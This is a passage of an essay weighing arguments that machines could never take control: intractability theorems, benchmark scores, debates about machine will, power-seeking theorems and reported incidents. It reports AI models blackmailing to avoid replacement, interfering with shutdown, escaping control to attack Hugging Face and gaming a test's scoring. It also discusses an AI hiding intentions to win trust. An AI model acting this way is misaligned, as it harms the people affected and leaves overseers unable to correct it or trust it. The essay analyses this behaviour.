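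Proponents of the complexity argument support it by counting possible conversations. Each remark depends on the ones before it, so the number of possible conversations multiplies with every exchange. After a few exchanges, it exceeds the number of stars in the galaxy. No training data could cover them all, so proponents conclude that no model can learn to converse.

The count of possible cases is right, but the conclusion follows only if machines can't generalise well enough from the examples they have. A learner doesn't need to see every case if it can find a pattern that extends to new ones. There are 100 quintillion ways to pair one ten-digit string with another, yet a child who has learned to add from a few dozen sums can add any of these pairs. One can try to prove results about how well machines generalise.

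### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to prove that human-level AI is impossible. They imagine an engineer working under better conditions than any real one. She may use any learning method and draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she has time for, but she must finish in a feasible amount of time.

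They call her task "AI-by-Learning". Each example pairs a situation with a behaviour, and the examples come from a probability distribution, D. For a situation *s*, let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *Bₛ* the set of appropriately human-like ones. A behaviour chosen at random would be appropriate with probability |*Bₛ*|/|*B*|. The engineer must find a program, no longer than a given limit, that does better than this by some non-negligible margin *ε*. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours would be appropriate, chance is 1 per cent, and her program has to do only somewhat better than that. She doesn't have to succeed every time she tries. Because these requirements are so weak, a proof that she can't meet them would be impressive.

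The theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. Technically, a problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square, and intractable if no method does. For an input of size 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 of them. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. An intractable problem still has solutions, and a method may find them for small inputs or for inputs that happen to be easy. The theorem therefore differs from Turing's result about halting, which rules out a general method however long one waits.

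The proof is a reduction, meaning that it shows how a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also give a fast method for a problem already known to be hard. In the hard problem, one receives examples that pair a string of symbols with a 0 or a 1, along with a guarantee. Either some short program predicts the second item perfectly, or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. In outline, the reduction goes like this:

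1. Suppose that the engineer has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the examples from the hard problem, treating the strings as situations and the 0s and 1s as behaviours.
3. Take the program it produces and test it on fresh examples.
4. If the program beats chance, answer that a perfect predictor exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

This would solve the hard problem quickly, with a small chance of error. The problem is NP-hard, so a fast solution to it would yield fast solutions to a vast number of others, including many scheduling and routing problems that computer scientists have been unable to solve quickly despite decades of work. Nearly all experts believe that no such solution exists, but nobody has proved it, so the theorem depends on that assumption.

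Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys", which may look like human minds but aren't. They don't conclude from this that the mind isn't a computer. They mainly advise cognitive scientists to use computational models as tools for theorising and to stop treating trained systems as if they were minds.

### Which data the theorem is about

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The assumption enters in the second step of the reduction, which gives the engineer's method examples from the hard problem. These can follow any pattern, including patterns about as difficult to detect as a good cipher. But the method only needs to learn human behaviour. If human behaviour has regularities that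 make it easier to learn, the method may exploit them and still fail on cipher-like patterns. It would then not solve the hard problem, so the reduction would not work.

Rapaport observes, in response to Landgrebe and Smith, that even if modelling complex systems is intractable in general, it may be possible to model some of them. Similarly, if experts are right about NP-hard problems, no fast method finds the shortest route through every possible set of towns. Delivery firms still plan their routes, because they need only good routes through real towns.

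Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. The first is defining "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour contains the hard patterns. The second is accounting for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns to others. A method whose preferences suit the data can learn quickly where a method without such preferences would fail.

If the theorem applied to human language, even a slight improvement on chance should be out of reach for long inputs, but language models predict the next word of long texts far better than chance. Defenders can correctly reply that a theorem about how difficulty grows with input size doesn't rule out success at any particular size. Still, the most natural explanation is that human text is much easier to learn from than the worst data a mathematician can devise. I think the theorem is true of learning in general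 but that nobody has yet justified applying it to people.

### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar environments

Landgrebe and Smith take their definition of intelligence from the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that an animal acts intelligently if it responds suitably to a new kind of situation, suddenly and without trial and error. They say that ChatGPT and similar systems can't do this. If that is right, such systems should do badly when put into an unfamiliar environment and left to work out its rules.

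ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this. It is a set of small, abstract, turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence. Players start without knowing the rules or the goal, so they have to try actions, see what changes, infer what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The games require no language or special knowledge, and the score takes into account how many actions the player needs compared with people. The foundation keeps the games used for official scores private, which makes it harder for developers to train a system on them.

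People can solve all of the environments in ARC-AGI-3. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), which looked like strong support for Landgrebe and Smith. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

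The scores differ because they come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The 62.7 per cent comes from the Standard harness, which the foundation uses for every company's models so that it can compare them like for like. The other score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which let Astra use OpenAI's features for managing its context, the record of earlier moves and results available to the model as it plays. The gap between the scores therefore does not show improvement over time. The lower score is better for comparing models, but the higher one is at least as relevant to the question of what machines can do, because a model together with its memory software is still a machine, and anyone using it for something important would include the software.

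The foundation does not claim that Astra is an AGI, and the result doesn't refute everything Landgrebe and Smith say. Each game is a computer program with fixed rules, so in their terms it is a logic system. They can still maintain that machines will fail in a playground full of small children, or in front of a heckler, where people's actions change the rules. The test also allows exploration, which Scheler's definition excludes, though that definition would exclude a good deal of human cleverness too. But the March score was surpassed about six months later, so it was not evidence of a permanent limit, and it is now hard to defend the claim that such systems can deal only with what was in their training material.

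### From "not equal to us" to "no danger to us"

Even if both arguments succeed and no machine ever equals a human being in everything, the claim in the title of Landgrebe and Smith's book, that machines will never rule the world, still doesn't follow. The last step in the reconstruction above, that machines can't exceed the human level if they can't reach it, would hold if intelligence were a single quantity, like height. But a machine can be worse than people at some things and far better at others. Landgrebe and Smith accept this when they say that AlphaGo is more capable than people at Go but not more intelligent.

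The claim that no machine equals a human in everything means only that, for every machine, people do some task better, which might be comforting a child or getting a pun. To rule out a takeover, an argument would have to show that every machine, and every group of machines, falls seriously short at some task needed for seizing power. Neither argument identifies such a task. Rapaport remarks in passing that a machine that misunderstood puns and responded badly in an emergency might still rule the world.

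The theorem has the same gap, perhaps a wider one. It concerns *human-like* behaviour, but an opponent doesn't have to be human-like to win, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without playing as he did.

Landgrebe and Smith could try to fill the gap by arguing that societies, markets and wars are complex systems, so no machine could model them well enough to control them. But no human government has an adequate and synoptic model of society either, and some have held on to power for generations, so a limit that humans and machines share doesn't determine which of them would win. Simon argues along these lines that an upper bound on how well computers can cope would still leave room for machines that outperform people at the tasks that matter for gaining power. Even someone who accepts the case against AGI may agree. Ragnar Fjelland's contribution to the issue of *Cosmos + Taxis* devoted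 to the book (*C+T 12:5+6*) is titled "Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world".

In their answer to Simon, Landgrebe and Smith say he has overlooked that seeking power requires a will, which they think no computer can ever have. The answer doesn't mention complexity or any task that machines would fail.

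## The case that machines have no will to dominate

Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no computer can have a will belongs to a tradition older than electronic computers. Its members can accept, at least for the sake of argument, that machines might become extremely capable. They hold that a capable machine would still be a tool, with no aims of its own to set against its owner's. If they are right, no machine could have a propensity to take control, however much ability and access people gave it.

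Some of the appeal may come from the word "machine". *Can Machines Think* cites a dictionary that contrasts a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will". By that definition, a machine cannot have a will. But this is no more reassuring than Lucas's narrow definition of a machine, because a definition doesn't determine how a computer will behave.

### Whether anything comes out that people did not put in

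In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything, and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She was warning against exaggerating the engine's powers, not discussing whether machines might rule. But her remark can be extended into an argument against takeover. If a machine originates nothing, the argument goes, it can't originate a wish to dominate.

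Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the popular form of this belief, that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He noted that people often take this to mean they can step in at any time and change what a machine is doing. He argued that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations, which can make them both effective and dangerous. As evidence, he cited checkers programs that learned to beat the people who had written them.

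Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer behind the best-known of those programs, replied in *Science* a few months later with an article he called a refutation. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. His main argument was that some of a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's own, specified in advance, and the rest are "subsidiary intentions", which the machine derives from those by following rules the programmer also supplied.

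Samuel's argument allows for moves that the programmer didn't foresee. A checkers program may give up one piece to capture two in a position its author never imagined, but it does so because the author programmed it to win. In Samuel's view, a program can't acquire a new purpose except through an occasional malfunction. He thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

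This last step is too quick, because many philosophers think that people's choices have ordinary physical causes and that people still have wills. If they are right, a mechanism could have a will too. But Wiener's warning doesn't depend on machines having wills. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) quotes a 1952 passage in which Wiener had himself denied that they did. The danger, Wiener wrote, came from machines as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

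His examples from 1960 fit that description. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. A bottle factory that runs for maximum output can bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. A machine that learns strategy from war games may win on points while destroying the country it serves, if the rules for winning leave out what the country cares about. Each of these agents pursues a goal somebody gave it, rather than one of its own, and that goal differs from the one the person meant.

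Wiener argues that people may not notice the mistake in time to correct it, because a machine may act so fast that they understand what it is doing only after it has finished. He compares them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because the brain receives no information about the position of the limbs. People may likewise have the means to stop a machine but lack the information to know when they should. He therefore advises making sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

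Wiener also makes a less convincing argument. He says that slave owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible, and that the same will be true of machines. But a slave has interests before being enslaved, and Samuel denies that machines have any, so Wiener is assuming what he needs to prove.

Samuel's program partly supports each man's position. Samuel reported that it learned to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that might matter, such as control of the centre of the board. He didn't tell it how much weight each feature deserved, or even whether it was good or bad. The program worked that out from play, so its skill included something Samuel hadn't put in. That skill shouldn't be exaggerated, though. *Arthur Samuel's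 Legacy* uses a much stronger program to re-examine a famous game that Samuel's program won, and finds serious blunders on both sides.

Samuel's program learned new ways to win at checkers, but its goal was still the one he had chosen. He was therefore right that learning need not create a new final purpose. Wiener's worry requires only what Samuel called subsidiary intentions, however, because a machine can derive one that its programmer would have forbidden.

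The phrase "specified in advance" also describes Samuel's checkers program better than it describes a modern language model. Developers choose the training data and a procedure for adjusting the model, and they reward some kinds of answer over others. They don't write down the model's aims in a form they could inspect, so they can't confirm that it acquired the aims they intended. Samuel could still correctly say that everything the model does comes from people in some way, but this doesn't rule out a disastrous mistake, which would also come from people.

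In 1981, after Wiener's death, Samuel judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" because computers had contributed so much to human progress. That was a reasonable judgement of the machines of the time. In the same comments, Samuel criticised Wiener for having treated difficult tasks as impossible in 1952 and for not foreseeing how much computers would improve. Anyone who infers from the computers of 1981 what no computer could ever do could make the same mistake.

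### Malice and consciousness

Searle's argument, from a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, depends on whether the machine has goals at all, not on who chose them. It is based on his Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for matching symbols. The answers are so good that people outside take the person for a Chinese speaker, yet the person understands none of the Chinese. Searle says a computer is in the same position, so running a program is never enough to produce understanding.

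According to COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, Searle distinguishes what exists whatever anyone thinks from what exists only relative to an observer. Human consciousness exists in its own right, but a computer that prints "4" after somebody enters "2 + 2" has done a sum only in the sense that people interpret the marks that way. If computers don't add without people to interpret them, they don't resent anybody either.

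Searle admits that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that nobody needs to care whether a computer that flies an aeroplane or wins at chess is conscious. But he argues that the malicious motives people fear in a superintelligence would have to be real, and that they can't be real without consciousness. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine concludes from this that computers endanger people only when people misuse them, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions.

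Landgrebe and Smith make a similar argument. They hold that machines have no will because nobody can model the will mathematically. In Dormehl's interview *Why AI will never rule the world* (2022), Smith says that a machine without a will can't have an evil will, and that without an evil will "there's nothing to be afraid of". He allows that people may fear machines as they fear guns, but says the evil then lies with the people who build and program them.

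This argument is partly right. Saying that a computer hates humanity may misdescribe it, and that mistake could let its makers escape blame. But the absence of an evil will doesn't show that there is nothing to fear, since people reasonably fear many things that have no will, including floods and viruses. Smith's comparison with guns leaves out the relevant difference, which is that a gun doesn't search for ways to hit its target or change its approach when somebody blocks the first one.

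In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument and shows that it still doesn't rule out a robot uprising. Searle has conceded that a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a duplicate would contain structures that function as beliefs and desires, even if no experience accompanied them. Häggström calls these z-beliefs and z-desires, with "z" for zombie. If a person can form a desire to wipe out humanity, the duplicate can form the corresponding z-desire and act on it in the same way.

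His more practical example is a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions by playing fast games against itself. It may learn to value having both rooks on the same file in certain positions, though no programmer told it to, and it will then manoeuvre to put them there. Searle can call this a z-desire, but that does not stop the program from winning.

Searle's concession about chess therefore weakens his argument. If an unconscious program can beat a person who is trying to win, he needs to explain why a lack of consciousness would stop a program from beating people in a conflict outside chess. He could point out that people gave the chess program its goal, but this is Samuel's argument and has nothing to do with consciousness. He could also say that the real world is far harder than chess, but that would be an argument about capability.

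In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed a way of speaking about wants that leaves consciousness aside. He says it is legitimate to ascribe a want to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. An opponent who knows that a chess program "wants to protect its king", for example, knows which moves to expect. Anyone assessing whether a machine is dangerous likewise needs to know what to expect from it.

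*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, also argues that Searle and the roboticist Rodney Brooks are attacking a Hollywood plot in which machines acquire pride or anger and rebel, whereas Bostrom is concerned about systems that become very good at planning. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the concern is simply "the ability to make high-quality decisions". The quality of a decision here means how well its results score on the measure the designer specified.

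Russell gives a mathematical reason why good decisions in this sense can be bad for people. Suppose the outcome depends on *n* variables but the designer's measure includes only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The system will often push the other variables to extreme values if this improves the score even slightly. For example, a program that plans deliveries might control speed, fuel use and the length of drivers' shifts. If its measure includes only delivery times, it will schedule 20-hour shifts whenever they save a minute. The program has no malice towards the drivers, but their exhaustion doesn't affect its score. The owner hasn't misused the program as somebody might misuse a gun, either, so Levine's summary leaves out the case that worries Russell most.

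### Drives that come from evolution

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes an argument that does not depend on any claim about consciousness. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he treats intelligence as the ability to find means to an end, and argues that the ends come from somewhere else. Humans often want to dominate rivals and accumulate resources because they descend from creatures that competed to survive and reproduce. Engineers build AI by a different process, so Pinker sees no reason to expect it to have the same desires. He thinks people who fear a takeover are projecting human psychology onto software.

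Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in their 2019 essay *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. They say people confuse the two because in social primates, including humans, cleverness and the pursuit of status have gone together. LeCun has also pointed to orangutans, which are highly intelligent but mostly solitary and show little interest in dominating one another. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) cites this essay and Steven Pinker as examples of the view that the worry that AI will seek dominance comes from treating AI systems as if they were human.

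This is a better argument than Searle's because it is compatible with machines having goals, and relies only on there being no reason to assume that domination is among them. It also starts from a premise Bostrom shares, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If so, nobody can infer from a machine's intelligence that it wants to rule.

Machines that did not evolve could still have a drive to dominate, because evolution may not be the only source of such drives. Language models learn from text by people, who write at length about rivalry, ambition and the fear of death, so a model could learn to act out these motives. There may also be something like selection among machines. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition between companies could favour systems that are good at spreading and hard to remove, whatever their designers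 prefer. Both suggestions are speculative, but anyone arguing that machines *cannot* have a drive to dominate has to rule them out.

Pinker also objects to the literal-minded genie in Wiener's examples. He finds it absurd that a system could be clever enough to outwit humanity yet too stupid to see that its owner didn't want a disaster. He considers weighing conflicting goals part of intelligence. Current language models are some evidence in his favour, because they usually interpret badly worded requests correctly. But a swindler can understand a victim's wishes perfectly without being moved by them. Pinker's own separation of intelligence from goals implies that a machine could likewise understand people's wishes and still pursue something else.

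### Power as a means

A machine could also seek power without valuing it, because power helps with other goals. Russell made this point in a public exchange with LeCun in 2019. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, and a person who might switch it off first. If the robot can prevent this, its best plan is to do so, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. It needs no survival instinct or wish for power. LeCun answered that designers would build in safeguards, much as laws restrain people and companies. That is a reasonable hope about what engineers will do, but LeCun is also conceding that machines might need safeguards.

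Instrumental convergence is the general version of Russell's point. Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to pursue the same means because those means serve many different goals. Among humans, for example, money is useful both to someone who wants to cure malaria and to someone who wants to collect vintage cars.

A small example shows how this can happen without any built-in drive. A robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, somebody shuts it down for good. If it goes right, it reaches a junction, from which it can move to A, B or C and stay there. The robot cares only about where it ends up, so its goal amounts to a ranking of four outcomes: shutdown, A, B and C.

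Suppose a robot can either be shut down or go right to a junction that leads to A, B or C. There are 24 ways to rank these four outcomes. Shutdown comes first in 6 of them, and A, B or C comes first in the other 18. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best, the robot would therefore go to the junction under three quarters of possible goals. With 99 places beyond the junction, the share would be 99 per cent. In each case, the robot goes right because the outcome it ranks highest is usually on that side, not because it dislikes being shut down as such.

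The proof by Turner and colleagues is a much more general version of this count. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function represents a goal by giving each state a score. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward possible. Optimal policies stand in for the behaviour of a highly intelligent agent.

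The authors define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. In symbols,

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where the average runs over a range of reward functions. *V\**(*s*) is the greatest total reward that the agent can collect starting from state *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the outset, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

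Suppose every score in the robot's world is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the robot is stuck with a single score, which averages 1/2. At the junction it can choose the best of three scores, which averages 3/4. The junction therefore gives the robot more power, in the everyday sense that it keeps more options open.

The central step in the proof is to take any goal that makes shutdown the best outcome and swap the scores of shutdown and A. The new goal makes A the best outcome, so the robot should go right. Since every goal that favours shutdown has its own counterpart that favours A, goals that favour shutdown can never be in the majority among the rearrangements of a given set of scores. Turner and colleagues prove that a similar swap works in any environment where the outcomes on one side contain a copy of those on the other. In particular, they show that for most rearrangements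 of any reward function, an agent maximising its long-run average reward will avoid ending up in a state it can never leave, provided there are at least two other states where it could settle.

In a simple model of the video game Pac-Man, death is a final state that the player can't leave. If moving left means running into a ghost, most reward functions favour another direction, because a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes. This holds even though most of these reward functions look nothing like the game's usual scoring.

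In the theorem's model, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals, even though nothing in the model has feelings, an evolutionary past or a will in Searle's sense. This answers the charge that anyone who expects machines to resist shutdown must be confusing them with people. The theorem does not show whether real machines behave this way.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

In most real tasks, the agent sees only part of its situation, and even superhuman systems that learn by trial and error rarely find the optimal policy. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to such tasks, but say that their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power. They also don't yet have a formal account of when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it away from others. In a small environment they construct, the choice that offers more power is optimal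 for only a third of goals, because for the rest it is a detour.

The word "most" refers to a count of the ways of rearranging rewards, and developers don't pick one of these at random. If they deliberately give the highest reward to stopping when somebody asks, the robot at the fork should go left, however many other goals would have sent it right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good goals, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Training also adjusts a system until its behaviour earns reward, which doesn't guarantee that the system ends up aiming at reward or at any single goal.

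Several philosophers have examined how much such results support the fear of a takeover. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. One general difficulty, which Bales also points out, is that gaining power is different from taking it from others. A robot that keeps three rooms within reach has sought power by the formal definition, but it hasn't disempowered anyone. To show that humans would lose control, one also has to show that a system would want far more power, take it from people, and do so despite whatever else it had learned to value.

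J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagines a perfectly rational agent with randomly selected desires and asks which choices it is more likely to make. He finds that the agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more options later. He finds no such tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources. He concludes that these tendencies offer at best weak support for the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

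Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) finds some truth in the thesis that they will, but suggests it may have limited use for prediction. One often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. Control of a bank helps with some goals and control of a laboratory with others, and neither offers everything the other does. This problem shrinks when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since an option that opens almost every possibility is better for almost every goal. The criticism is therefore least reassuring about a system able to overpower humanity, because Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts most in that case.

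These are good objections to a confident forecast that AI will seek power, but they give much less support to the claim that it cannot. A forecast is about the systems that people will actually build, so it matters a great deal that their goals aren't random. The impossibility claim is about every system in its class, and the coffee robot is a coherent description of a machine that resists people with no will of its own. To defend the claim, a sceptic would have to show that nobody could build such a machine and that no training process could produce one by accident. Designers may well be able to build systems that don't seek power, but this doesn't show that all systems will be like that.

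### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers could test AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models from several developers into fictional companies. In some scenarios, the model learned that the company planned to replace it. In others, it learned that the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Models from every developer sometimes took harmful actions against the company, including blackmail, when that seemed the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal.

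The scenarios were contrived, and the researchers had deliberately closed off better options, so the results don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use. It is also unclear why the models acted as they did. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55 per cent of the cases where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was merely playing along with an obviously fictional scenario, but it doesn't show whether the model was protecting itself, serving its assigned goal or continuing a story in the usual way.

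In the same year, Palisade Research, a non-profit, found that some models interfered with a shutdown that would have stopped them from finishing a set of simple problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined the set-up and found that the models complied once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the task. They concluded that confusion about the instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. Palisade later reported that several newer models still sometimes interfered when explicitly told not to. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain some of the resistance but probably not all of it, and even the rest may come from too strong a tendency to finish tasks rather than a drive to survive.

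The most serious evidence comes from outside planned experiments of this kind. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that coordinated over several days through an unauthorised shared message board.

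About 1,200 agents used the board, according to Greenblatt (2026) in a summary under the same title. The agents ran on a small number of models and could read one another's messages, so one agent's idea could quickly spread to the rest. The figure therefore doesn't represent 1,200 independent decisions to break the rules. Still, a group of agents coordinated on a plan that their developer hadn't chosen and would have forbidden, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that machines do only what people intend.

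The agents' motives are less clear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* relays OpenAI's account, in which the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Greenblatt's summary puts more emphasis on sustained efforts to make the test's scoring system accept answers that didn't deserve to pass. In both accounts the agents were trying to do well on a test, and neither gives any sign that they wanted to rule anybody. Samuel could argue that people supplied the aim of scoring well and that everything else was a subsidiary intention. Wiener could reply that he had warned about this, since the agents pursued the score their developer specified instead of the honest work it was supposed to measure.

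A mistake about the facts can look like defiance, as Anthropic's explanation of a similar incident involving its Claude models illustrates. Claude's instructions for a security exercise said that it had no internet access and set no limits on which systems it might enter. Anthropic says that Claude therefore took the real systems it encountered for part of the exercise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* gives this account but judges the behaviour more severely, as a case of a model pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. The two readings are compatible if the model noticed a reason for doubt and went on regardless. An AI agent's written reasoning can help explain why it acted as it did, but it may omit or misstate the actual cause.

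Together these cases make it very hard to maintain that AI systems never act against their developers' wishes. They don't show that such behaviour is typical, because the reports leave out the far larger number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Pinker, LeCun and Zador could also still be right that machines don't desire power as an end in itself, because none of these cases shows such a desire. The agents' behaviour fits instrumental convergence better, since they gained unauthorised access because it was useful for an ordinary task. It also fits simpler explanations, such as training that rewarded high scores without sufficiently penalising unacceptable ways of getting them.

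Which of these explanations is right matters for predicting what more capable systems will do. An agent that cheats because training rewarded high scores may stop once the test is over, and better training might fix the problem. An agent that has learned to value access and continued operation for many purposes would carry the habit into other settings, perhaps including ones where far more was at stake. The Decoder reports that METR had by then documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies, and that METR has asked the companies to log such cases and submit the most serious ones to deeper investigation. A central question would be which "motives" drove the behaviour.

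## The case that greater intelligence does not bring control over the world

Some sceptics accept that a machine could be far more intelligent than any person, and even that it could want control, but deny that it would gain control. Brilliant people often lose elections, lawsuits and wars to less brilliant ones. If intelligence gives people so little control over one another, far more intelligence might not give a machine control over everyone.

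These sceptics disagree about what would limit an advanced AI. Some point to experiments that nobody can speed up, or to institutions that change slowly. Others think the future is too unpredictable for even the best strategist to plan far ahead.

### Experiments take time

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) rejects the idea that intelligence is a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, geniuses further up and superintelligence above them. Nobody can rank a parrot, a horse and an octopus this way, because they are good at different things. Squirrels remember where they left thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects machines to bring many new kinds of thinking, none of them better than human thinking in every respect. Like Landgrebe and Smith's argument, this leaves open whether a machine could be better than humans at what matters in a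 struggle for power.

He also objects to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading the literature and thinking, because the work requires experiments on living cells, which take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than the world they model only because they leave things out, so researchers must check them against reality.

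François Chollet, who created the Keras software library and the first ARC-AGI test, made a related argument in 2017. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary that intelligence is "situational". Chollet sees a brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, other people and a culture, and he thinks that people's environment currently limits them more than their brains do. He also argued, as quoted in Mind Matters (2018), that none of the billions of human brains so far has, on its own, designed an intelligence greater than itself. That is true, but no single brain has designed an airliner either. Large teams with computers build AI systems, so the failure of individuals working alone is weak evidence about what such teams, or teams of machines, could do.

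Chollet later made the point more moderately in an AI Podcast interview clip, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. He accepts that a system can improve itself and that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but he expects no explosion because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

Engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project's time and a machine does the thinking *s* times faster, the whole project goes

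1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. However large *s* becomes, the gain can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*). A ten-month project with five months of experiments can therefore go at most twice as fast, and one with a single month of experiments at most ten times as fast.

Kelly and Chollet therefore make a strong case that AI won't cure cancer overnight. Their case is weaker where experiments are quick. A program looking for a security hole can test thousands of ideas on a copy of the software in an afternoon, and fraud requires no new science. An AI system seeking power could also use existing weapons and techniques.

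### Power and institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that talk of intelligence obscures the real issue of power. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them vastly more power. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they compare a machine with people who have AI of their own. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

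Their main reason is that AI gains influence when people put it to use, which they do slowly. Electric generators existed for nearly 40 years before they raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings and their work. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. A widely sold program for predicting sepsis, whose inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

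Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to require a system to perform well on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, nobody will put it in charge of a factory.

A system might behave well in minor matters so that people will trust it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that the people looking for it can examine the system from the inside. Nobody knows how well that works on a system much more capable than today's. Their history of slow adoption also concerns technology that people choose to adopt, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could do so without the company adopting them. They also explicitly leave out military AI because they say it needs a separate analysis. That is reasonable in an essay about the economy,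 but it leaves a large gap in any argument that machines could never acquire the means to coerce people.

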